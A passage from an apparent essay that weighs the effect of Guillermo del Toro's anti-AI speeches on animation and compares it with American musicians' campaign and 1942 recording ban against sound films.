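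Opponents of AI have been active since May, but nothing links their work to del Toro. The letter to Annecy appeared a month after his speech and the Manchester ban six months after it. Animators had been angry about AI for years, so both could easily have happened without the speech. Governments also had their own reasons to warn about AI's risks to creativity. AFP's *France, SKorea warn at film summit of AI risks to creativity* (2026) reports that France and South Korea did so in September, at a film summit whose guests included executives from Disney and Sony Pictures.

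Speeches can have effects that nobody records, such as a student in the audience deciding to learn sculpture or a producer feeling slightly embarrassed about a plan to replace a crew. Del Toro asked people only to leave a mark, which is hard to measure and doesn't require a change in the rules. It would be unfair to expect two words after a screening to alter an industry, but also wrong to claim that they did.

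### The musicians and the talkies

American musicians fought a similar battle when recorded sound reached cinemas. Their union, the American Federation of Musicians, estimated that about 22,000 of them lost theatre jobs in the three years after 1927, while sound films created only a few hundred jobs for musicians. The union campaigned against "canned music" through the Music Defense League, which it set up in 1930, and spent more than $500,000 on advertisements. Some showed a robot playing an instrument for a bored or unhappy public. The union argued that machine music had no soul and asked readers to send in a coupon to show their support.

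The advertisements failed, and the theatre jobs didn't come back. Cinema owners preferred not to pay for an orchestra, and the Depression left people with little money to spend for the sake of principle.

The union did better when it stopped appealing to audiences and refused to work. On 1 August 1942 its president, James Petrillo, stopped members from making records. The record companies held out by selling existing recordings and by recording singers, most of whom weren't in the union, with choirs instead of bands. Decca settled in 1943, and Columbia and RCA Victor in November 1944. The companies agreed to pay a small royalty on each record into a union fund, which the union used to hire musicians for free public concerts. A successor to that fund still pays for concerts.

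The musicians never stopped recorded music or got their orchestras back into cinemas, but they did win payment and preserve some live work. Del Toro's speeches are closer to the advertisements of 1930, since he asks people to value something that a cheaper product may replace. The 2023 strikes were closer to Petrillo's ban, and they produced enforceable rules.

A strike like Petrillo's is less likely to work against AI companies. Record companies in 1942 needed musicians for every new song, so they eventually had to settle. AI companies have already trained their systems, so a strike by illustrators would hardly affect them. Screen actors and writers have more leverage because studios still need them, but they will lose some of it as the programs get better at acting and writing.
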